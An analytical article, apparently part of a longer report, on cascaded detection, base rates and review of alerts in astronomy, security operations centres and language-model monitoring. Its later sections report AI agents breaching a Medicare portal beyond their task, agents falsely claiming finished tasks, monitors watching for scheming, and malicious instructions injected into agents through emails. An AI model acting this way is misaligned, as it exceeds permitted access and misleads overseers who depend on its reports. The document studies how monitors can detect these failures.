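Lasair's filter is more exposed to the loop because it learns directly from the live stream. Its developer uses active learning, in which the program picks the alerts for a person to label next. But the program picks only from alerts that score above 0.5 and belong to objects with at least two detections, so the filter never trains on anything that Rubin has rejected. This does little harm while the filter classifies only alerts above the same cutoff. If Rubin lowers its cutoff, as planned, and Lasair does the same, Lasair's filter will have to classify low-scoring detections without having trained on any.

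## Reviewing the alarms that remain

The candidates that get through every filter usually go to a person, who decides which ones need a response. This reviewer is one more classifier in the cascade, with their own recall and false-positive rate. Reviewers also have limited time, so some candidates may never get a decision:

overall recall = filter's recall × share of kept genuine events that someone reviews × reviewer's recall

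In the running example, the better filter keeps 195 candidates a day. Two analysts can review them in a day at 12 an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed. The weaker filter keeps about 10,100, which would take about 105 analysts. Ten analysts working in random order would get through 960 of those and see only about nine of the 95 genuine events, however good their judgement.

Much of the evidence about reviewers comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of one SOC on real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. If reviewers had 83% recall and a 17% false-positive rate, about 82% of the alarms they accepted from the better filter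 would be genuine, compared with 4% from the weaker one. Twelve people are too few to establish a typical error rate, but the calculation shows how much a reviewer's precision depends on the share of genuine alarms in the queue.

### What analysts count as a false positive

People who face too many false alarms tend to stop responding properly to real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recall the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Detection software flagged the malware, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

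The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The figure in the title came from one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." This was his impression rather than a measurement. Other participants' figures varied widely. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

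Analysts also disagreed about what a false positive is. Many reserved the term for an alarm with no security-related event behind it. They used "benign trigger" for an alarm that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an alarm about an outdated version of Java that a company has chosen to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99%. This may explain why an earlier interview study found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

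A benign trigger still takes a reviewer's time, so a filter meant to find attacks should discard it. But the alert may contain nothing that distinguishes it from an attack. One SOC investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that the networking team had installed a new security tool. A filter could have recognized the traffic as benign only with access to a record of the change.

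Incentives also affect reviewers' thresholds. In interviews, analysts at companies that monitor other organizations' networks said they forwarded doubtful alarms to customers to avoid looking incompetent or incurring fines. This raises the analysts' recall but leaves customers to deal with more false alarms. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers recruited participants through senior contacts, mostly at British security companies.

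### Measurements of a real alert stream

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They also worked out what had caused the alerts from the last 20 months of that period.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
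| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The base rate is about one alert in 13,000 if only successful attacks count as genuine, but more than one in four if failed attempts count too. Nearly all the failed attempts were scans for vulnerable machines, and an automatic system had already blocked the addresses responsible, so an analyst had little reason to review those alerts.

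Recall per alert can also be very different from recall per attack. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one break-in. An analyst who recognized any one of those 1,101 could have uncovered the whole incident.

After automatic blocking, a team of nine still had about 13,800 alerts a day. In the largest of the three incidents, the attacker entered a database server at 3:42 one morning, and the first alert followed two minutes later. An analyst recognized the attack at 7:11. Across a longer record of incidents, attacks tended to begin outside working hours and were most often discovered between 8 and 10 in the morning.

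Better review would not have caught four of the 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022, because the network monitor raised no relevant alert for them. Users or other sources reported those attacks. The figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network and exclude alerts from software on individual machines. Some of the unexplained alerts could have come from attacks that nobody discovered.

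### The low-prevalence effect

Reviewers can miss rare events even when they have time to examine everything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

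In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people could still distinguish them from other objects but had in effect raised their threshold for reporting one. A higher threshold is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but not if a miss is far worse.

Haste also contributes to missed targets. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the volunteers caught many of their own misses. They had noticed the target but responded too quickly. That explanation suits rapid image searches better than half-hour security investigations, although analysts under pressure to close cases may also answer too soon.

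Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because the second session was clearly a test.

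In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), Gur, Rockette and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But they measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which does not change when a reader only moves the threshold for calling an image abnormal. Their result is therefore compatible with a higher miss rate at low prevalence.

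The evidence closest to SOC work comes from *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018). Participants in a simulated office job handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages. However, each person in that group saw only three attacks, and the task was much simpler than investigating an alert.

### How a filter might improve reviewers' recall

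Removing spurious candidates makes genuine events more common in the queue, which should lower reviewers' thresholds. The two filters in the running example produce queues in which 0.9% and 49% of candidates are genuine, close to the lowest and highest levels in the 2005 experiment. If reviewers missed events at the same rates as the volunteers in that experiment, they would find about 67 of the 95 genuine events in the weaker filter's queue and 88 in the better filter's.

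A stricter filter could therefore discard some extra genuine events and still increase the number that reviewers find. At these rates, a filter that produced the 49% queue would need to keep only 72 genuine events for reviewers to find as many as they did in the longer queue.

This benefit is a hypothesis about SOCs and has not been measured. As in any cascade, the false alarms that reach this last stage may be harder to reject, and reviewers with lower thresholds will accept more of them. The filter may also have discarded the genuine events that an alert reviewer would have recognized.

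Operators can measure reviewers' recall by placing known test cases in the queue. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that they were tests. A SOC could replay records of a past or simulated attack. Ten cases a day would add about 5% to the better filter's queue. If analysts recognized 240 of the 300 cases in a month, their estimated recall would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

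Test cases added after the filter measure only the reviewers, whereas the injections described earlier test the whole system. These cases have to look like ordinary work, because analysts who learn to recognize an artificial username will score well without getting better at finding attacks. The operator also has to reveal each case promptly, before someone shuts down a real server in response.

Test cases can also reduce the low-prevalence effect because they make positives more common and give analysts feedback about missed attacks, which they rarely get otherwise. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped volunteers keep a suitable threshold when targets later became rare. However, raising the share of positives in the weaker filter's queue to 5% would take about 430 test cases a day. The measured recall would then apply to the queue with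 test cases in it, and recall might fall if the operator removed them.

### Ranking by probability and cost

When a team can't review the whole queue, it can sort the alerts by the probability that each is genuine. This finds as many genuine alerts as possible for a given number of reviews, but it doesn't account for how much harm each attack could do.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies a cost rule much like the earlier one to security alerts. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the rule escalates every alert with a probability above about 9%, whether or not anyone has time to review them all.

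With limited time, a better order ranks each alert by

probability × harm prevented / review time

Suppose an alert on a central file server has a 2% chance of being genuine and, if it is, responding would prevent $1,000,000 of damage. An alert on a laptop has a 30% chance of being genuine and, if it is, responding would prevent $20,000. The expected benefits are $20,000 for the server and $6,000 for the laptop, so the server comes first. But if the server takes four hours to investigate and the laptop takes half an hour, the expected benefit per hour is $5,000 for the server and $12,000 for the laptop, so the laptop comes first.

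The damage estimates are usually guesses, and operators may never review alerts that always rank low. They can reserve some time to review a random sample of these alerts, as in a discard audit.

### Grouping alerts from one incident

Grouping related alerts reduces the number of decisions a reviewer has to make. In the database break-in, 1,100 of the alerts concerned the same server within a few hours. A system that grouped alerts by machine and day would have presented them as one case, which is easier to recognize as an attack than any single alert.

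A group that is too broad can hide an attack. If a server produces 500 harmless alerts a day and an attack adds two, an analyst may close the whole group after reading the first few. Grouping can also lose evidence. The supercomputing centre's monitor combined scans from one address into a single alert without listing the machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify a target for only 52% of the alerts until they searched the much larger connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years. A grouped alert should therefore keep a link to every original record.

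### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting, popularized by users of Splunk's security software, assigns points to each alert and totals them for each user or machine. An analyst receives a case only when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a crashing PDF reader adds 20 points, a new user account 30 and heavy outgoing traffic 40. With a threshold of 80, no single alert would trigger a review on its own, but all three on one machine in a day would.

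Some SOCs have reported large improvements, such as raising the share of genuine alerts from 7% to 33%. These reports are anecdotal, so Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues tested the underlying ideas on eight sets of labelled alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). They ranked individual alerts instead of setting a threshold for each machine, which let them compare queues of any length. Five modules each scored every alert from 0 to 1, and a weighted average combined the scores.

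| Module | What raises an alert's score | Mean area under ROC curve | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule level | A high severity rating from the rule's author | 0.72 | 12% |
| Accumulation | Many alerts from the same machine within a minute | 0.81 | 24% |
| Variety | Many different rules triggered by the same machine within an hour | 0.87 | 44% |
| Rarity | Few alerts of the same type within a day | 0.48 | 10% |
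| Aperiodicity | No regular timing within a day | 0.57 | 10% |
| All five combined | A high weighted average | 0.92 | |

To test the combination, the researchers ranked the alerts in each dataset using the average of the weights that had worked best on the other seven. Six of the datasets are pairs from three simulations, which weakens the test because the weights for one dataset could draw on another tool's alerts about the same attack.

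The combined ranking still did well on the datasets where attacks were rarest. In one, 44 of 9,186 alerts were genuine, and the top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of them. Ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. An analyst reading that top 10% would find more than 20 false alerts for each genuine one.

Rarity's poor average may partly reflect the choice of data. In some of the simulations, attacks caused a large share of the alerts, and in one they caused 98%, so attack alerts were not rare. On the set with 44 genuine alerts, rarity alone had an area of 0.99, while accumulation had 0.66. At the supercomputing centre, the three successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined all produced unusually rare combinations of alerts. Three attacks are weak evidence, but the average score is a poor reason for an operator who rarely sees attacks to dismiss rarity.

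In live data, accumulation can favour machines that always attract attention. At the supercomputing centre, 2.3% of the targeted addresses accounted for 55% of the alerts about attempted attacks. A ranking based on raw counts could put the same public servers at the top every day. Comparing each machine with its own history or with similar machines would help.

With a one-hour window, the best version also has to wait 30 minutes before scoring an alert, because it counts the alerts that come after that one as well as those before. Using only earlier alerts reduced the average area from 0.92 to 0.75. An attacker could also spread the steps of an attack over a longer period than the window.

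Only one dataset contained real everyday activity from a company, and the researchers had simulated the attack in it. They left out another set with two genuine alerts among 130,000 because so few would have made the results unstable. This was statistically reasonable, but it removed the set whose base rate was closest to that of successful attacks in the Illinois data. The study shows that the method can improve the order of a queue, but no analysts took part, so it didn't test whether the method reduces fatigue. Uetz and colleagues suggest it as a baseline for methods that need more computation, since an ordinary desktop computer ranked 413 alerts a second with one processor thread.

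### Triage by language-model agents

A language-model agent can investigate an alert by searching the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss it or pass it to an analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organizing this work, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The test contained 1,247 alerts from a four-day simulation that Uetz and colleagues also used, and 225 of those alerts were related to an attack.

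The simplest approach, which made a few searches and then decided, performed best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The others missed up to 70.2%. The researchers traced many of the mistakes to three habits:

- **Treating an empty search as reassurance.** One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records.
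- **Reviewing its own reasoning.** When one approach reconsidered its decisions, it corrected 16 mistakes and turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.
- **Dismissing too easily.** The agents did about as much searching before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, although nobody would check a dismissal.

Their own system, AIDA, uses several agents. One gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. Another challenges that verdict using the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. A judge agent then decides or requests more evidence, and it requires a stronger case to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

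The debate between agents may not be the main reason for the improvement. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone matched the full system's recall of 92.6% with less than a fifth as much text. The full system had higher precision (98% versus 91%), but the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant. Better instructions for gathering evidence may account for most of the gain in recall.

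The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules, both about failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that kept only alerts from those rules would have had 97.8% recall and no false positives, better than AIDA on both measures. Nobody could have known this without labels, but it means that a system can do well on the test with little investigation. AIDA caught only one of the five alerts from the other stages of the attack, which included the attacker gaining greater control of a machine.

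Attacks made up 18% of these alerts, whereas successful attacks accounted for only 0.01% of alerts at the supercomputing centre. If AIDA had the same error rates there, it would wrongly escalate about 290 alerts a day and correctly escalate about two, for a precision of 0.6%. At the reported $0.109 per alert, processing the centre's 25,000 daily alerts would cost about $2,700 a day.

The comparison depends on what counts as an attack. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test concerned scanning or searching for weaknesses. If a SOC counts every such attempt as genuine, 18% is not unrealistic, since failed attempts caused 27% of the alerts in Illinois. But an agent that escalates every attempt would send analysts thousands of alerts that a simple blocking rule could handle.

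Tsegai and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which 20 of 337 alerts were genuine. AIDA caught 19 of them and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts. This suggests that the method does not depend entirely on the first scenario, but 317 harmless alerts are far too few to measure the false-positive rate that a live SOC would need. A more convincing test would run the agent on weeks of real alerts, insert several kinds of attack, and compare it with risk-based alerting at the same number of escalations.

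## Sorting flags raised on deployed language models

Companies that run language models watch for people using the models to cause harm and for misbehaviour by the models themselves, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. A monitor flags some conversations and agent runs (a run is everything an agent does on one task), and a second classifier or a person decides which flags matter. The base-rate arithmetic is the same as for supernovae or intrusions, but users and models can change their behaviour, and people often disagree about whether a flagged conversation was harmful.

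### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which safety and security staff reviewed. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden plan.

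If the monitor checked 20 million runs, it raised a moderate alert on one in 20,000, or about seven a day. One analyst could review those in about 35 minutes at the rate Erbacher assumed, 12 an hour. OpenAI could set a much lower threshold, since ten times as many alerts would still take one analyst less than a day.

Many of the 1,000 alerts came from tests in which employees tried to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests work like injected events, but estimating recall from them requires the number of tests run as well as the number flagged. Calculating precision on ordinary work would also require leaving the tests out.

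The absence of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only if the monitor would detect scheming when it occurred. A monitor with 90% recall for scheming would miss both of two independent cases 1% of the time. With 10% recall, it would miss all of 28 independent cases about 5% of the time. Nobody can measure recall on real cases before finding some.

OpenAI's monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with incidents that might otherwise have escaped notice. The employee reports serve as the independent detector described earlier, and the strength of this evidence depends on how many there were. If there were ten, recall for that kind of event could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

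Even hundreds of reports would cover only what employees notice. An employee will probably notice an agent that deletes a week's work, but may well overlook one that reads files it shouldn't. If the monitor also misses those reads, comparing its flags with the reports can still give a recall of 100%, however many such cases there are.

According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor did not cover a further group of runs that made up less than 0.1% of traffic. In 20 million runs, that could be up to 20,000, twenty times the number of moderate alerts. Problems could be more common in those runs if they came from unusual setups. Human reviewers also see only the sessions that the monitor flags, which protects employees' privacy but prevents those reviewers from doing a discard audit.

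### Deciding what counts as a genuine event

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 artificial records of agents at work. In some records, the harm develops over a series of user requests, and in others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. Most of the monitors were language models that gave messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

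The researchers measured recall with at most 10% of harmless records flagged. They also measured how often a monitor's first flag came in time, meaning after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the harmful goal. The table shows results for three monitors based on Google's Gemma 4, with the threshold chosen separately for each measure.

| What the monitor judges | User's requests: recall | User's requests: flagged in time | Malicious instruction: recall | Malicious instruction: flagged in time |
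|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |

The monitor that evaluated the whole conversation did best on the first kind of harm but failed on the second, where it flagged at least 63% of harmless records at any threshold. Every record of the second kind contained a malicious instruction, and the harmless records were the ones where the agent ignored it, so a monitor could only distinguish them by the agent's actions.

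The researchers also made 1,644 copies of harmful records, changed so that the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of the copies on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A company that wants to find malicious users might count them as correct.

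Whether refused requests count as genuine events can change the measured performance more than a better classifier would. Suppose a model helps with 100 harmful requests and refuses another 2,000, and a monitor flags 95 of the first group, 800 of the second and nothing else. Precision is 11% and recall is 95% if only completed harm counts, but they are 100% and 43% if every harmful request counts. The Illinois supercomputing centre faced the same question about failed attacks.

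People can also disagree about when harm begins. Most of the flags that missed the time window came too early. The researchers inspected 21 of these early flags. Many concerned preparatory steps, and only one of the records contained nothing harmful up to the flag. A reviewer might accept most of those flags. In the records of users' requests, language models had labelled where the harm began, and two different models given the same 40 records chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. The timing results are therefore less certain than the recall figures.

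A 10% limit on false alarms is reasonable for comparing monitors, but far too high for reviewing live traffic. In the running example, it would allow about 100,000 false alarms a day for 94 genuine events. The monitor could still be useful in the middle of a cascade. The researchers chose thresholds on the same records they used for testing. When they chose thresholds on separate records instead, for users' requests the share flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

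### Precision at realistic base rates

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for online platforms. The test used 2,332 artificial messages and conversations in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages, about half of them harmful. They covered six kinds of harm, including bullying, romance scams and the recruitment of people to move stolen money. Many of the harmless examples, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, closely resembled harmful ones.

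On English text, recall ranged from 85% to 94% across the six kinds, and the false-positive rate from 0% to 4.3%. Tuzhykov also calculated precision at assumed base rates. The table extends this calculation to the running example's base rate of 0.01%.

| Detector | Base rate 0.01% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 0.2% | 18% | 53% | 71% |
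| Recruitment to move stolen money | 0.5% | 36% | 74% | 86% |
| Romance scams, cautious estimate | 0.2% | 20% | 57% | 73% |

The romance-scam detector produced no false positives, but it was tested on fewer than 120 harmless English examples. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%, which Tuzhykov used for the cautious estimate. Precision at a 1% base rate could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. A platform could measure the detector's precision by labelling a sample of the flags on its own traffic.

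The harmless examples were probably harder to classify than ordinary messages, in which case precision would be higher than these figures on most platforms. But the review removed 22 ambiguous cases that a live service would have to classify. Tuzhykov was the only human annotator. A company hired by the service's vendor paid for the study, although Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

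With precision this low, a company needs a second stage. Cascades work for language models much as they do elsewhere, and Constitutional Classifiers++ and the Gemini probes, described earlier, are working examples. The first stage can be much simpler than either if it only has to detect a narrow kind of event.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. The main data came from 9,876 simulated customer-service runs in which a database recorded whether the agent had done what the customer wanted. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of them. Advani trained a small classifier to separate these 616 from the successful runs, using decision trees on counts of words and word pairs. With 10% of runs flagged, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best language-model judge found 13%.

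The two figures come from test sets with very different base rates. The classifier flagged 100 of every 1,000 runs in its test, and 50 of those were false claims. If those 50 were 72% of the total, there were about 70 false claims per 1,000 runs. The judge also flagged 100 of every 1,000 runs, and 58 of those were false claims. If those 58 were only 13% of the total, there were about 450 per 1,000 runs. Even a perfect judge that flagged 100 runs per 1,000 could have found no more than 22% of those false claims.

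The published rates allow a rough correction for the different base rates. At the classifier's base rate of 7%, the judge would find about 16% of false claims by flagging 10% of runs. Its precision would be about 11%, compared with the classifier's 50%. These estimates are uncertain because the judge's test set was small, but the classifier's advantage is much too large for the difference in base rates to explain.

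Advani found that the judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. Only the small classifier had learned from labelled examples, so the result does not show that small models are better in general. A larger network trained on the same labels performed about as well. An operator with a few hundred labelled examples of a narrow failure should try training a simple classifier before paying for a large model to judge every run.

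The 72% may be too high. Advani does not say how the runs behind it were divided between training and testing. The area under the ROC curve was 0.940 when the same tasks could appear in both sets and 0.825 when they could not. Advani also used phrases in the closing message to label failed runs, so the classifier could learn to recognize them. But a version trained without the closing messages did almost as well, with an area of 0.924 instead of 0.934.

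The classifier takes about 1 millisecond per run, and the judge takes about 4 seconds. The classifier would be a fast first stage, but the judge would be a poor second one because combining their scores raised the area only from 0.834 to 0.855. A program that checked the database for the promised refund would be a much better second stage because it would use evidence that neither the classifier nor the judge has.

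### Threshold guarantees when users and models change

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied the conformal rule described earlier to outputs while a model is still writing them. Another model scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold to limit the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm at any step. They also tested a stricter version that stays within that limit with a chosen level of confidence.

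In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms within their limits. Recall depended on the model that supplied the scores. On one set of harmful conversations, a model trained for that type of data caught nearly all the harm, while on another set a general safety model caught less than 80%. On mathematical solutions, with a false-alarm limit of 30%, a dedicated checker caught more than 90% of wrong answers, while using scores based on the writing model's confidence in its words caught about half.

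Their limits on false alarms were 5% or higher, again far too high for reviewing live traffic. Calibrating to a limit of 0.01% at 95% confidence requires about 30,000 harmless examples. An operator can collect these easily, since almost all traffic is harmless. Limiting missed events is harder because it requires examples of genuine events, which are rare.

At the running example's base rate, a random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain about three genuine events. If the operator labels all 30,000 as harmless, one of those three could receive the highest suspicion score and set the threshold. The monitor would then miss almost every genuine event. People should therefore check the most suspicious conversations in the calibration set before using that set.

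Schirmer and colleagues assume that calibration data and future data come from the same source. This assumption is safer for supernovae, which do not respond to a filter, than for misuse, because people can change what they ask a model after being blocked. A threshold that missed 1% of last month's misuse may miss much more of next month's, and the calibration data would not show the increase.

The models change too, often without anyone trying to avoid detection. When Advani's classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, their areas under the curve fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Classifiers trained on runs by 2024 models and tested on runs by newer models reached at most 0.73. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the area to 0.83 for a simple linear classifier, but the decision-tree version got worse, probably because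 it fitted those few examples too closely.

An update to the monitor itself can have the same effect. The vendor in Tuzhykov's study released new versions almost daily. Tuzhykov sent 443 examples in identical form to two successive versions, and recall rose from 90.0% to 97.3% while the false-positive rate rose from 2.2% to 3.1%. The next update could lower recall. Even with the version fixed, 3.2% of all examples received a different decision in at least one of three identical runs.

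After an update to the monitor, an operator can rescore the old calibration events and choose a new threshold. That doesn't work when users or the monitored model have changed, because the old conversations no longer represent current ones. The operator then needs new genuine events, which may take months to collect, and until then the old guarantee applies only to past performance.

### Artificial cases and the lack of a catalogue

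Injecting artificial events avoids the wait for genuine ones, provided the two are similar. Tuzhykov's results show how much recall can depend on the model that writes the examples. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Anthropic's Claude and 89.5% of those written by Google's Gemini, but only 19 of the 28 (68%) written by Alibaba's Qwen, which Tuzhykov used only for this check. With so few examples, the true figure for Qwen could be anywhere from 49% to 82%. Messages from real offenders might be easier or harder to recognize than any of these.

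Recall also depended on who wrote the message. The service flagged 95% of harmful messages from perpetrators but only 64% of other people's reports of ongoing harm. A test containing only perpetrators' messages would have missed this weakness, just as tests without variable stars missed the weakness of Rubin's first filter. The main test did not use the service's special settings for reports, so a platform that uses them might get better results.

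Astronomers can use catalogues of known objects to find real objects that a classifier missed. Operators of language models have no comparable list of people who intended to misuse a model or of agents that acted against their instructions. They know mainly about the cases that the monitor flagged or someone reported.

Some events leave a separate record. In Advani's data, the database shows whether the agent changed the booking, whatever the agent claimed. A company could also compare the systems an agent contacted with a list of those it had permission to use. Such records can identify genuine events independently of the monitor. They cannot show why someone asked a question, so they help much more with agents' actions than with misuse in conversation.

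### Audits of private conversations

Stratified discard audits transfer well in principle, because their estimates do not depend on accurate scores or stable behaviour. But the discards are people's conversations, and the random audit described earlier would require reading about 238,000 of them for one day of the running example. Nearly all would be harmless, and many would be private. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and a discard audit extends that surveillance to people the monitor had cleared.

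Stratifying the sample by score would reduce that number. A company could also have a language model label the sample and show people only the cases it labels as genuine, but it would then need another way to measure the model's recall, such as test conversations.

Another option is to audit only users who consent. The results would then apply only to them, and people who plan to misuse a model are unlikely to volunteer. Deleting conversations after a short time also protects privacy, but auditors then can't return to them when new evidence appears.

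These objections mostly don't apply to a company's own evaluation and training runs, because no customer is involved. The Next Web reports that Anthropic audited 141,006 of its evaluation runs after OpenAI's first agent incident became public, and disclosed incidents of its own. A company that keeps its records can search all of its internal runs again whenever its classifiers improve.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

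In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to files behind a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

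TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the breach early on 19 June, Australian time. It says OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

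None of these accounts establishes whether a monitor flagged the run in June. There are at least three possibilities:

- No monitor was checking the run. OpenAI would then need to extend its coverage.
- A monitor checked the run and did not flag it. OpenAI would need a better classifier or a lower threshold.
- A monitor flagged the run, but nobody reviewed the flag or a reviewer dismissed it. OpenAI would need to improve its review process.

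The monitor that OpenAI described in March covers employees' coding agents, and nobody has shown that it also covered this evaluation, so it would be wrong to count the case as a miss by that monitor. Information Age describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, which leaves open whether any other monitor was watching it.

In early September, before the Medicare case became public, The Next Web concluded that manual audits and outside researchers had found the known breakouts by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and that automated detection had found none. The later account of the Medicare discovery fits this pattern but does not confirm it. People could not have read billions of runs, so software must have selected the ones they examined. The public record also understates how often monitors catch problems, because a run that a monitor stops early is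 less likely to become a public incident.

The review's size also shows why audits need precision. If software searched two billion runs and wrongly flagged only one in a million, people would still have 2,000 false alarms to examine. According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Some of that time may have been necessary, but a live monitor would have to decide much faster to prevent harm.

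According to Cyprus Mail, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI then sent its warning to a public address for reporting security problems. Information Age reports that staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

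OpenAI could settle the question about June by publishing whether a monitor covered the run, what score the monitor gave it and whether anyone reviewed it. If no monitor scored the run, the case shows a gap in coverage and is not evidence about any monitor's recall. If a monitor gave it a low score, the run is a confirmed miss, and OpenAI can use it to look for similar runs that its monitors discarded.
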